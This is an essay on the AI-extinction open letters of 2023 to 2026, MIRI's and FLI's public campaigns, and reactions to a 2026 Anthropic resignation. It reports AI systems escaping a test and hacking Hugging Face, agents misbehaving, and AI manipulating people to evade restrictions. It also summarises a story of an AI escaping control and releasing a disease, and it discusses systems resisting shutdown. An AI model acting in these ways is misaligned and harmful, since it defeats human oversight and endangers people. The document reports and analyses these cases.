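Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked less famous signatories why they had signed. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), they sent 143 emails, mostly to the earliest signatories, and received 37 contributions, 21 of them through interviews. Almost none of the contributors had much hope of a pause when they signed, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter warn about. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed although he "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory had not read the whole letter.

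Most of the signatories who replied wanted the letter to draw attention. Some hoped to give companies an excuse to be careful, since none could easily slow down alone. Others were thinking of regulators. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. The sample is small and self-selected, so it cannot show what share of all the signatories held these views. But it does show that even an early signature from an expert could mean much less than agreement with the text.

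Some of those who most feared extinction thought the letter was too weak. Aaronson noted in *If AI scaling is to be shut down* that Yudkowsky had called in TIME magazine for a complete shutdown of efforts to build ever larger AI systems. Yudkowsky did not sign the letter, although Nate Soares, executive director of the institute Yudkowsky founded, did.

### Hinton leaves Google

Geoffrey Hinton was also missing from the list. He still worked for Google, which had bought his company in 2013, and he was careful in public. When CBS News asked him that March how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, he replied, "It's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say." Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* quotes this answer alongside what he said in May, after his departure from Google became public. By then he thought machines were very close to being more intelligent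 than people and would become much more so, and he asked, "How do we survive that?"

Hinton announced his departure in a New York Times interview published on 1 May. According to Fortune (2023), he said he partly regretted his life's work because he could not see how to stop "bad actors" from misusing it, and that he consoled himself with the "normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it. In other interviews he warned that fake text and pictures would soon flood the internet, and that an AI system might learn from people how to manipulate them to get around its restrictions.

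Two days after the Times interview, Geoffrey Hinton told a technology conference that he was "sounding the alarm". According to MIT Sloan, he had long believed that computer models were less powerful than the brain, but now saw AI as a fairly imminent existential threat. He doubted that anyone could limit its development, so he offered little remedy and could hardly have joined FLI's call for a pause with any confidence.

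Many people took Hinton's resignation for a protest against Google, but he corrected this on Twitter the same day. He wrote that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google", and that the company had "acted very responsibly", DW reported. He was not revealing secrets, and other experts could examine his reasons as well as he could. But his reputation made the fear much harder to dismiss as ignorance of the technology, because he had helped to invent it.

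### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May, four weeks after the news about Hinton, CAIS released its statement, with his name first among the signatories. They declared that the world should make it "a global priority" to reduce the danger of AI causing human extinction, as it should with pandemics, nuclear war and other threats to whole societies.

In a short introduction to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers said that people could find it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks. They wanted to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts took these risks seriously. A belief is common knowledge when people hold it and also know that the others hold it. A researcher who fears extinction but expects colleagues to laugh will probably keep quiet. A public list of signatories shows the researcher which colleagues share the worry.

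Altman and Gates, whose names pranksters had put on the first letter, did sign the second. So did Hassabis, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and senior people from Microsoft and Google. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) stressed the scientists who signed, describing Hinton and Bengio as the two most cited computer scientists in the world. It also mentioned that no leaders from Meta had signed. The center confirmed signatories by email or personal contact and avoided a repeat of the false signatures.

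| | Pause letter | CAIS statement |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 22 March 2023 | 30 May 2023 |
| Length | About 600 words | 22 words |
| Demand | A pause of at least six months, then new safety rules and regulation | None beyond treating the risk as a global priority |
| Signatures | More than 30,000 by September 2023 | Hundreds |
| Company heads who signed | Musk, Mostaque | Altman, Hassabis, Amodei, Mostaque |
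| Notable absences | Altman, Hassabis, Hinton, LeCun | Musk, Wozniak, LeCun |

Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, told Fortune that the statement was so short because the main message could get lost in a longer one and "people might object to small details". Meyer (2023) reported this in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* and recalled that Altman had criticised the March letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". The 22-word statement had even less nuance, as Meyer noted, but it no longer asked for a pause.

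### Famous names or a clear demand

FLI's letter gathered far more signatures because anyone could sign it. The CAIS statement had more influential signatories, above all the heads of the companies that would have had to stop work under FLI's proposal. The main reason was probably that the CAIS statement made no demand. Timing may also have helped, since it came out after Hinton had spoken and after FLI's letter had made such warnings more respectable.

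The CAIS statement was vague about what to do, but it described the danger more bluntly than the March letter, which does not contain the word "extinction". In 2015, FLI had avoided even the word "risk" to hold its coalition together. Eight years later, scientists and executives were willing to sign a warning about extinction, provided they did not have to endorse any specific action.

Neither text was legally binding, but if a company endorsed the pause letter and then trained a larger model, anyone could point to the contradiction. By contrast, Altman could sign the CAIS statement and go on building more powerful systems without contradicting it. Meyer suspected that part of the statement's appeal was that it made the technology look powerful and left the companies' options open, but Hendrycks hoped it would inspire people to think about policies.

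A clear demand does not always drive away eminent scientists. Hinton and Bengio both signed FLI's 2025 call for a ban on developing superintelligence, according to BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*. Company heads have more to lose from such a demand, and their signatures also surprise the public most.

### Did the letters change policy?

No pause took place. Google said in May 2023 that it was training a new model, Gemini, and released it in December. Altman had said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he presented this as a correction to an early draft of the letter, not a concession to it.

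The Future of Life Institute nevertheless counted the letter a success, saying in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) that it had "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". The institute listed what had happened since: a tougher draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in the US Congress, emergency meetings at the White House, and polls showing widespread concern. Tegmark told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause. He had mainly wanted people to feel safe discussing whether to slow down, without being called "Luddite scaremongers".

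FLI asked for more than it expected to get, as campaigners often do, and this makes its letter harder to judge. The letter did not achieve what its text demanded, but FLI claimed success by a looser standard that almost any public discussion would meet.

FLI's list is hard to interpret because ChatGPT and GPT-4 could have caused both the pause letter and the political activity. Politicians were using the same chatbots as everyone else. The White House met the heads of AI companies on 4 May, and Altman and Marcus testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May. Both events came before the CAIS statement, so it could not have caused them. The pause letter came earlier and may have helped, but the timing is weak evidence that it did, because senators had good reason to question OpenAI anyway.

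The best evidence of influence is an April 2023 call to action from twelve members of the European Parliament (2023) who were working on the AI Act. They wrote that they had taken note of FLI's letter, shared some of its concerns, and agreed with what they saw as its core message, that powerful AI needed serious political attention. They promised rules specifically for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that developers can adapt to many tasks, and the final Act of 2024 included such rules.

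Even here, the letter was only one of several influences. The same members said that the arrival of powerful AI, and the public's access to it, had prompted them to think again. EU governments had already put general-purpose AI into their own version of the law in December 2022. Dragoș Tudorache, who helped lead the Parliament's work on the Act, called the demand for a pause "unnecessarily alarmist" but saw it as another sign that politicians had to pay attention, according to Fox News. The letter probably strengthened the case for rules that were already on the way, but it would be hard to show that it did more.

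In the letter's first week, FLI claimed two effects that look weaker on inspection. It said that UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, had used the letter to press governments on AI ethics. UNESCO did respond to the letter, but by calling for the use of a framework that its member states had adopted in November 2021, as Fox News reported. FLI also mentioned that the Center for AI and Digital Policy had asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases. The center's president, Marc Rotenberg, had signed the pause letter, so the complaint is poor evidence that the letter had persuaded anyone new.

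The twelve members of the European Parliament had also asked Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and President Biden to convene a world summit on AI. Britain held one instead, at Bletchley Park in November. The government announced it on 7 June, eight days after the CAIS statement. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had already discussed existential threats with Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on 24 May, so the companies' direct access to him may have mattered as much as anything they signed.

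The CAIS sentence proved easy to repeat. Von der Leyen (2023) read it out in full that September in *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*. This shows that the warning had reached the top of European politics, though the EU had begun working on its AI law long before the sentence existed.

Six months after the pause letter, its signatories disagreed about how much had changed. Jaan Tallinn called the public's response "mindblowing". Russell used to joke that aliens would email humanity to announce their arrival and get an out-of-office reply. He wrote that since the letter, governments had returned to the office and finally read the email. Marcus saw "a lot of talk, and lots of photo opportunities", but no new laws and no commitment from any large technology company to be open about its training data.

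The public seems to have been less curious than officials were. Trippenbach and colleagues found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite both letters and the Bletchley summit, and that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero. Such figures usually show searches relative to a peak, so a value near zero can still represent many people, and people can worry about a news story without looking it up. Still, if the letters had started a lasting public conversation, the searches should have shown some trace of it. Interest in "AI regulation" did rise in late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

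## Why did the institutes turn to mass campaigns?

The letters of 2023 got the attention of ministers and company heads, but no government stopped anyone from building more powerful AI. Over the next three years, several institutes concluded that politicians would not do so unless voters pushed them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) came to this view because it had lost hope of solving the technical problem in time, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) did so largely because it no longer trusted the US government.

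### MIRI changes its mind

For most of its history MIRI wrote for people who might work on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led the institute, wrote that the research programme it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". MIRI spent the next two years regrouping. In January 2024 the new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced in MIRI's strategy update that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. The communication was meant to support the policy goal, an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans.

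Bourgon wrote that GPT-4 and its predecessor had impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they expected. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023, the median estimate was that AI would match human abilities within nine years. People outside the field had also been more receptive to the warnings than MIRI expected. Yudkowsky's article in TIME calling for a shutdown was the magazine's most visited page for a week. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, began by asking the guests for their p(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.

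Web traffic and one senator's question were weak evidence that public opinion had moved. But MIRI was comparing public campaigning with research it already thought had failed, so even a small chance of success looked attractive. Bourgon wrote that policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us" and that every other plan he knew of looked worse.

Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, dissented in a footnote to the update. She thought that MIRI was best at research, and that the debate lacked technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, for government scientists, regulators and decision makers at AI companies. She saw less need for philosophical arguments aimed at the public. One reader worried that if alignment research seemed to make progress in the next few years, MIRI would lose its credibility on everything else, because it had staked its reputation on the problem being difficult.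 Another reader replied that people should trust MIRI less if it turned out to be wrong. That rule is honest, but it makes a public campaign depend heavily on one prediction.

### The case for bluntness

Gretta Duleba, MIRI's communications manager, set out the plan that May in the post *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (MIRI, 2024). The objective was to convince the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. Duleba expected ordinary politics to weaken any strong law into a useless compromise. She argued that politicians would pass and enforce a strong law only if they understood that the technology would kill everyone, "including their children". The wider public mattered because elected politicians want to please voters.

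Several people had told Duleba to be more diplomatic and preserve her credibility. She refused, partly because many other groups were already taking that approach. She wrote that many of those groups' employees agreed with MIRI in private but softened the message in public. Outsiders cannot check how common this was, but FLI's 2015 letter, which avoided even the word "risk", is the sort of text she had in mind.

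Duleba's plan distinguished "wave" content, such as interviews and social media posts, from "rock" content that stays useful for years. Someone might hear about MIRI on a talk show, look it up, read a book and then subscribe to a newsletter. MIRI had too little rock content, so it planned a short book for general readers and a detailed online reference for the complications the book would leave out. Duleba ruled out organising protests and building demonstrations of frightening AI abilities. She also wanted to find a spokesperson other than Yudkowsky, whose time and energy were already stretched, although the book was eventually published with his name first on the cover.

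### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding, a condition the title omits.

Yudkowsky and Soares start from the fact that engineers train an AI system rather than design it in detail, so nobody can tell from the billions of numbers inside it what it will end up wanting. They compare this with evolution, which gave our ancestors a taste for sweet food because sugar contains energy. Humans later invented sweeteners that contain no energy. Nobody watching early humans could have predicted that, and Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence's eventual goals would be just as hard to predict.

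In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that most goals a superintelligence might have would leave no particular place for living people. It would not need to hate anyone, they say, to take the energy and materials that people depend on. They admit that they cannot say how it would win a conflict with humanity, but point out that a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess program without knowing which moves it will play. They illustrate the danger with a story about an imaginary AI called Sable, which escapes its maker's control, acquires money and human helpers, and releases an engineered disease.

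They also argue that people would get only one attempt with the first AI system able to kill everyone. Researchers can practise beforehand, but only on weaker systems that lack that ability. The book compares this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot repair after launch.

Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty that puts large collections of AI chips under international monitoring, with a threshold as low as eight of the best chips of 2024. The treaty would also ban publishing research that makes AI more powerful or efficient. They think that if a country refused to comply and kept building, the others should be prepared to destroy its data centre by force.

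The book made the New York Times bestseller list. MIRI had asked its supporters to order copies in advance, and advance orders count towards first-week sales, so the ranking partly reflects the size of MIRI's existing following. Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, and the actor Stephen Fry both endorsed the book. The Guardian's reviewer found it clear but its conclusions hard to accept. In New Scientist, Jacob Aron judged the arguments superficially appealing but fatally flawed. Adam Becker's harsher review in The Atlantic was headlined "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying".

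More thorough criticism came from people who already took the risk seriously. The philosopher William MacAskill objected to the comparison with evolution, because developers can examine, test and retrain a system, and evolution could do none of this. Clara Collier, writing in the magazine Asterisk, argued that the case depends on a sudden leap in ability, which the book hardly defends. The comparison with a space probe is much weaker without such a leap, because researchers could learn a lot about the first dangerous system from the slightly less capable one before it.

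Yudkowsky and Soares answer that even gradual progress must at some point produce the first system that could win, and that a system may behave differently once it can. This seems right, but it supports the claim of a serious risk much better than it supports the near certainty in their book's title. A Harvard study of a talk on the book has tried to measure whether general readers found the case persuasive.

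### A ban with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted a demand that people could support without accepting all of this. On 22 October 2025 it released the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. According to FLI's *Artificial Intelligence* page, the ban should stay until the public strongly supports developing superintelligence and scientists broadly agree that it "will be done safely and controllably".

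The pause that FLI proposed in 2023 would have ended after six months unless extended, whereas this ban would continue until somebody showed that both conditions had been met, so the burden of proof would fall on the developers. FLI did not specify who would decide whether scientists agreed, or whether an opinion poll, parliamentary vote or referendum would establish public support.

The condition about the public widens the dispute beyond safety. Even if every computer scientist thought superintelligence safe, people could still refuse it to keep their jobs, or because their religion taught that it should not exist. According to Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development*, the statement's short introduction gives a similar range of reasons: economic obsolescence, loss of freedom and dignity, national security and "even potential human extinction".

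The signatories were just as varied. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and Paolo Benanti, a friar who advises the Pope on AI. Prince Harry and his wife Meghan got the most attention. Gizmodo put Harry in its headline, as did O'Brien (2025), *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) and Daily Sabah's *Prince Harry, Meghan join hundreds urging AI superintelligence ban*. Hawking's name had drawn attention in the same way in 2014, but this time the headlines also got the demand right. In 2015 reporters had turned a mild letter about research into a story about killer machines. A one-sentence call for a ban was much harder to distort.

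Daily Sabah counted more than 700 signatories on launch day. The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* soon reported more than 2,000. By October 2026, FLI had counted 134,015, over four times the total for the pause letter.

### Unions, churches and parents

FLI's next step was to recruit organisations with members of their own. Its chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, explained the step to The Verge, as quoted in AIChief's *AI's political resistance rises*. He said that only the US government and "the overall mass of humanity" could have imposed meaningful control on the AI companies. The government was now backing the companies, he said, which left only the public to restrain them.

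In early January 2026, about 90 political and community leaders met in New Orleans, according to Nguyen's *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*. FLI had also begun its work with AI researchers at a private meeting, in Puerto Rico eleven years earlier, but few of the New Orleans guests had any expertise in AI. They were invited because of the people they could reach. After several drafting workshops, the coalition announced the Pro-Human AI Declaration on 4 March.

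Hardin (2026), in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, listed the supporters. They included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, the Progressive Democrats of America and the parents' group Parents RISE!. The 33 principles come under five headings:

- **Keeping humans in charge**, which includes an off-switch for powerful systems and independent oversight.
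- **Avoiding concentration of power**, with no monopolies and no government bailouts for AI companies.
- **Protecting the human experience**, for example by testing chatbots for whether they increase suicidal thoughts before companies release them.
- **Human agency and liberty**, including privacy and a ban on legal personhood for AI.
- **Responsibility and accountability for AI companies**, with criminal penalties for executives in the worst cases.

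Only one of the 33 principles in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) deals directly with building superintelligence. It repeats the demand of October 2025 for a ban, with a small change. The ban may now end once scientists agree that superintelligence "can be done safely", whereas the earlier statement required agreement that it "will be". The new wording is weaker because scientists could agree that superintelligence can be built safely without agreeing that its developers will do so.

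The advertising campaign "Protect What's Human" had started on 9 February, a few weeks before the declaration. FLI paid for it, having grown rich from a gift of cryptocurrency in 2021. The campaign began in five states, all of which had a Senate election that November. Visitors to the declaration's website can join the campaign's mailing list. In September FLI gathered more than 650 leaders and advocates in Washington for a one-day assembly.

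Prominent figures in Silicon Valley and the White House have called FLI's work "AI doomerism" and said it will slow innovation and help China, according to an AFP report in Dawn. That criticism is harder to make of a declaration that consists mostly of rules on children, privacy and liability.

Aguirre's view of the government also needs some qualification. In April 2026 President Trump said in a television interview that there should be a "kill switch" for AI, and in May the White House set up a working group on the subject. Aguirre welcomed the group as recognition that large technology companies cannot regulate themselves.

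### How many people signed?

In September 2026 Scripps News ran the headline *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies*. Other accounts put the number of supporters at more than one million. But the declaration's own website lists 908 people and 313 organisations, because it invites only organisations and "prominent individuals" to endorse the text. Members of the public sign elsewhere, mainly through Ekō, a group that runs online petitions against large companies.

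| Figure | What it most likely counts | What people put their names to |
|---|---|---|
| 134,015 | Everyone who signed FLI's Statement on Superintelligence | A ban until both conditions are met |
| 908 people and 313 organisations | Invited endorsers of the Pro-Human AI Declaration | All 33 principles |
| "More than one million" or "millions" | Signatures on public petitions | Usually the five headings, sometimes a different text |

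Ekō's sign-up pages set a target of one million and show no running total, which fits "more than one million" better than "millions". It is less clear what people agreed to than how many signed, because the pages show different texts. Ekō's *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* links to the full declaration but opens with an attack on billionaires "like Elon Musk and Sam Altman". Ekō's *Support Pro-Human AI* shows only the declaration's five headings, as does a Change.org petition, *Sign if you agree protect people not Big Tech's profits* (August 2026). People who sign Ekō's *Say No To Reckless AI* endorse two sentences about dignity, work and accountability that do not mention superintelligence.

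That last page also contains a serious error in its description of some of the most powerful AI systems as "explicitly designed to resist being stopped". The scientists worry that systems might come to resist being switched off even though nobody designed them to. Readers who believe the page will think the solution is to punish malicious engineers, but the harder problem is that well-meaning engineers may not know how to prevent this resistance.

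The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), whose 2023 statement made no specific demand, has also joined a mass petition that makes a clear one. Team Human's *#TeamHuman* calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements", and CAIS has promised to deliver the signatories' names to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. Online creators, including the engineer Mark Rober and the animation studio Kurzgesagt, lead the petition. The organisers say these creators have more than 300 million subscribers, but that total counts many viewers more than once because it adds up the audiences of separate channels.

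### ControlAI's route through parliament

In its public campaign, ControlAI gives people a tool for writing to their legislators, and it also briefs those legislators in person. It reports that it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany since November 2024, and that most of them had never heard of superintelligence. More than 125 British lawmakers and 30 Canadian ones support the campaign. ControlAI partly credits the thousands of messages that the public has sent to lawmakers.

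The British supporters include a former minister for AI, Viscount Camrose, and a former defence secretary, Lord Browne. They make up less than a tenth of the two houses of Parliament, but that is still a large group for a subject hardly any politician discussed before 2023. They support a statement that superintelligence threatens national and global security and that the government should introduce binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. ControlAI itself wants a ban, so a legislator can support the campaign in good faith and later vote against a ban.

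ControlAI also briefs online creators and helps them make videos, which it sometimes pays for. In 2025 the popular science channel SciShow made a video about losing control of AI in partnership with the group. The partnership lets ControlAI reach viewers who would never visit its website and who already trust the presenter. Such a deal could also damage that trust. SciShow told its viewers about the partnership, so they could take it into account. If a creator concealed one, critics could easily dismiss both the warning and the creator.

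### What a broad coalition can agree on

Legislators find it hard to dismiss a demand as partisan when Steve Bannon and the Progressive Democrats both support it. A teachers' union or a church can also reach people who would ignore a physicist or a think tank. Such alliances are especially good at blocking proposals, because their members can oppose the same proposal for different reasons. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a measure meant to keep states from regulating AI for years. Bannon, child-safety groups and state officials from both parties had all opposed it.

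The declaration's supporters would need to agree on much more to bring about a lasting ban on superintelligence. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the technology arm of the largest American union federation, attached its own statement to the declaration. In it, the institute supports the "spirit" of the principles and lists eight policies of its own, on matters such as collective bargaining, copyright and retraining, but none on superintelligence. The institute also stresses the limitations of AI and the value of hands-on work, which fits poorly with a warning that machines may soon surpass people at nearly everything.

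Mustafa Suleyman set up a superintelligence team at Microsoft in November 2025, and he has also signed a declaration calling for a ban on developing superintelligence for now. He may see no contradiction, because he says he wants a "humanist" kind that stays under human control. But if someone building the technology and someone who wants to outlaw it can both sign, legislators cannot tell from the signatures what to prohibit.

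Supporters of a ban have opposite hopes for what should follow it. The declaration's preamble condemns an "influential fringe" that advocates altering or replacing humanity, and Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies accuses Silicon Valley of a "transhumanist project". But according to MIRI's strategy update, Yudkowsky and Soares would like people to enhance human intelligence first, perhaps by uploading minds to computers, and leave the alignment problem to the smarter humans who result. MIRI also thinks it would be a tragedy if nobody ever built superintelligence. Supporters can leave these differences unsettled until there is a ban and someone proposes to lift it.

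The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 shows that when people support a demand for different reasons, a compromise can satisfy some of them and not others. Many parents wanted to end nuclear tests because radioactive fallout was getting into their children's milk, while disarmament campaigners wanted to end them to slow the arms race. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which greatly reduced the fallout, but the superpowers continued testing underground for decades.

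FLI could win a similar partial victory. In March 2026 Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with the institute on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions. These measures may help families but would not slow the development of superintelligence, so Duleba's fear of compromise has some basis. But MIRI's alternative requires politicians to accept a much more frightening claim before they act, while a parent who wants safer chatbots is at least willing to start talking about AI.

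## Why did a researcher's resignation in September 2026 draw so much attention?

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher little known outside the industry, wrote a short post about leaving the AI company Anthropic. It passed 100 million views overnight, a number that FLI's film *Slaughterbots* had taken years to reach. The post repeated a warning that scientists and institutes had been giving for more than a decade.

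### Coxon's post and Hubinger's reply

Coxon was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". A self-improving system would help build a more capable successor, as Good imagined in 1965. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes Coxon's claim that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade. He added that executives who sound sensible in the press express fear in private.

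Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. Coxon argued that their researchers could see the danger but carried on because they expected a competitor to go faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not make such a decision alone.

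News reports disagree about when he posted this. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) dates the post to Monday, 7 September, while *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) dates it to Tuesday. The post's identification number, which on X encodes the time of publication, shows that Tuesday is correct. Coxon posted just after 5 p.m. on 8 September in California, when it was already 9 September in Europe.

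Less than 90 minutes later, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "Jacob is correct here". Hubinger personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but wrote that it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, added that senior employees were generally more worried than junior ones.

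Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, counted 159 million views for Coxon's post and 41 million for Hubinger's. As with *Slaughterbots*, one person can account for several views, and X counts a view whenever a post appears on a screen. Watching that eight-minute film also takes more attention than scrolling past a few sentences.

The news travelled well beyond X. Coxon gave interviews to large news organisations, and the singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) recalls that a friend who covers arts and culture asked her what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse". Newton, a technology writer, was less impressed at first because he had seen safety researchers resign before.

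### The company heads

OpenAI's leaders had begun warning about the pace of AI before Coxon resigned. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had just published an essay on self-improving AI and how poorly the world was prepared for it. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and an incident at OpenAI had shown how badly a large group of AI agents could behave.

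Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Anthropic promised to do this whatever the others did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Third, governments would try to reach an agreement that included authoritarian states. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that the heads of other large AI companies also supported a slowdown.

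The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) compares what Amodei and Coxon wanted. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. They largely agreed about the danger, but they differed on whether Anthropic should keep building. Coxon had suggested that the answer might include a temporary ban on making models more capable, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

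Amodei also wrote that a pause had "made little sense" in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. That is a fair objection to pausing for research, but it answers FLI's letter less well, because FLI wanted companies and outside experts to use the time to write safety rules.

### Why this warning spread and earlier ones did not

*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's post with earlier resignations. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, left in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that the world was in peril.

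| Warning | Date | Position | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | May 2024 | Leaving a senior safety post at OpenAI | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma | February 2026 | Leaving a safety team at Anthropic | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon | September 2026 | Leaving a pretraining job at Anthropic | 159 million |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | Still leading alignment science at Anthropic | 41 million |

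Leike was more senior than Coxon and knew more about safety, so expertise cannot explain the difference. Some people thought Coxon was more credible because of what he had given up. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, while other researchers who resigned over safety had presumably waited until theirs had. But he had been at the company for only four months, and he kept a financial interest in the industry through his OpenAI shares.

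The sacrifice made him harder to dismiss, but it probably did not make the post spread. The post already had more than 115 million views by the time Axios reported the sacrifice on 9 September. Most people who had seen the post by then could have known that he had given up a job, but Leike and Sharma had done that too.

Paddo instead says that the post spread because people still working at the companies confirmed it. Hubinger replied early enough for this to be possible. His agreement also answered the obvious doubt that Coxon might have been one unhappy employee with unusual views. But Hubinger's post had about a quarter as many views as the original, so many people must have seen the warning without seeing the confirmation.

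Hubinger had said similar things for years, as Newton notes, including in a 2022 talk where he guessed that an AI would kill us if it thought it had the chance. Hardly anyone outside the field noticed. His message was much the same in 2026, but his position had changed. In 2022 he was a researcher at MIRI, and by 2026 he had a leading safety job at a company worth $965 billion. What the public knew about AI had also changed.

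In July, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That may explain why Coxon's warning drew attention, since journalists explaining loss of control could now point to a real event rather than a film. Coxon told Wired that the incident also helped persuade him to speak out.

Yet the incident alone was not enough to draw this much attention. Later that July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories, who included Anthropic's co-founders and Pachocki, had far more authority between them than Coxon, but their letter drew much less attention. Its wording was probably part of the reason, since "pacing" sounds more like a matter for specialists than "gambling with our lives". This gives some support to Duleba's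 case for bluntness at MIRI. The comparison is imperfect, though, because investigators didn't publish their account of the Hugging Face incident until late August, after the letter came out.

In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) puts more weight on AI's visible successes. He argues that people who had ignored the subject began to think it might matter to them as AI achieved results such as OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Live Science, OpenAI published that result the day Coxon resigned, so it can't have done much to prepare the public. A general impression that AI was becoming very powerful is a more plausible explanation, but it is harder to test.

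Lambert also argues that fear attracts attention because it is the simplest story and people can't look away from it. This must be part of the answer, but it was just as true in February, when Sharma's warning reached about a million views. Lambert accounts for this by comparing earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, which he says had dried out by September.

Lichtenberg thinks that anger about data centres, the huge buildings full of computers that AI needs, did much to make the public ready to react. Surveys found that opposition to data centres became the majority view in February and March 2026, and over the summer the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania both moved to restrict them. Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning, which fits this explanation. But many people were worried about their electricity bills, which gives them little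 reason to expect human extinction, though it does give them a reason to distrust AI companies.

Luck and preparation also mattered. According to paddo, The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his post. Lambert suspects that Coxon had asked safety campaigners to help spread the post, which Lambert calls normal practice, but he thinks nobody involved expected such a response. Hinton had also arranged an interview with The New York Times when he left Google, so a prepared story cannot be the whole explanation.

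As a post spreads, people may find its claim more believable because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it themselves. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call this an availability cascade. Lichtenberg stresses that this can happen to a true claim as easily as to a false one. Coxon's 159 million views are therefore no evidence that he was more likely to be right than Leike.

The most convincing explanation is that the events of 2026 had made many people ready to listen, and a blunt post that a senior colleague quickly supported happened to be the one that caught on. It is impossible to tell from a handful of cases how much each cause contributed, especially since the incidents, the successes and the anger about data centres came within a few months of each other.

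### Demands for evidence

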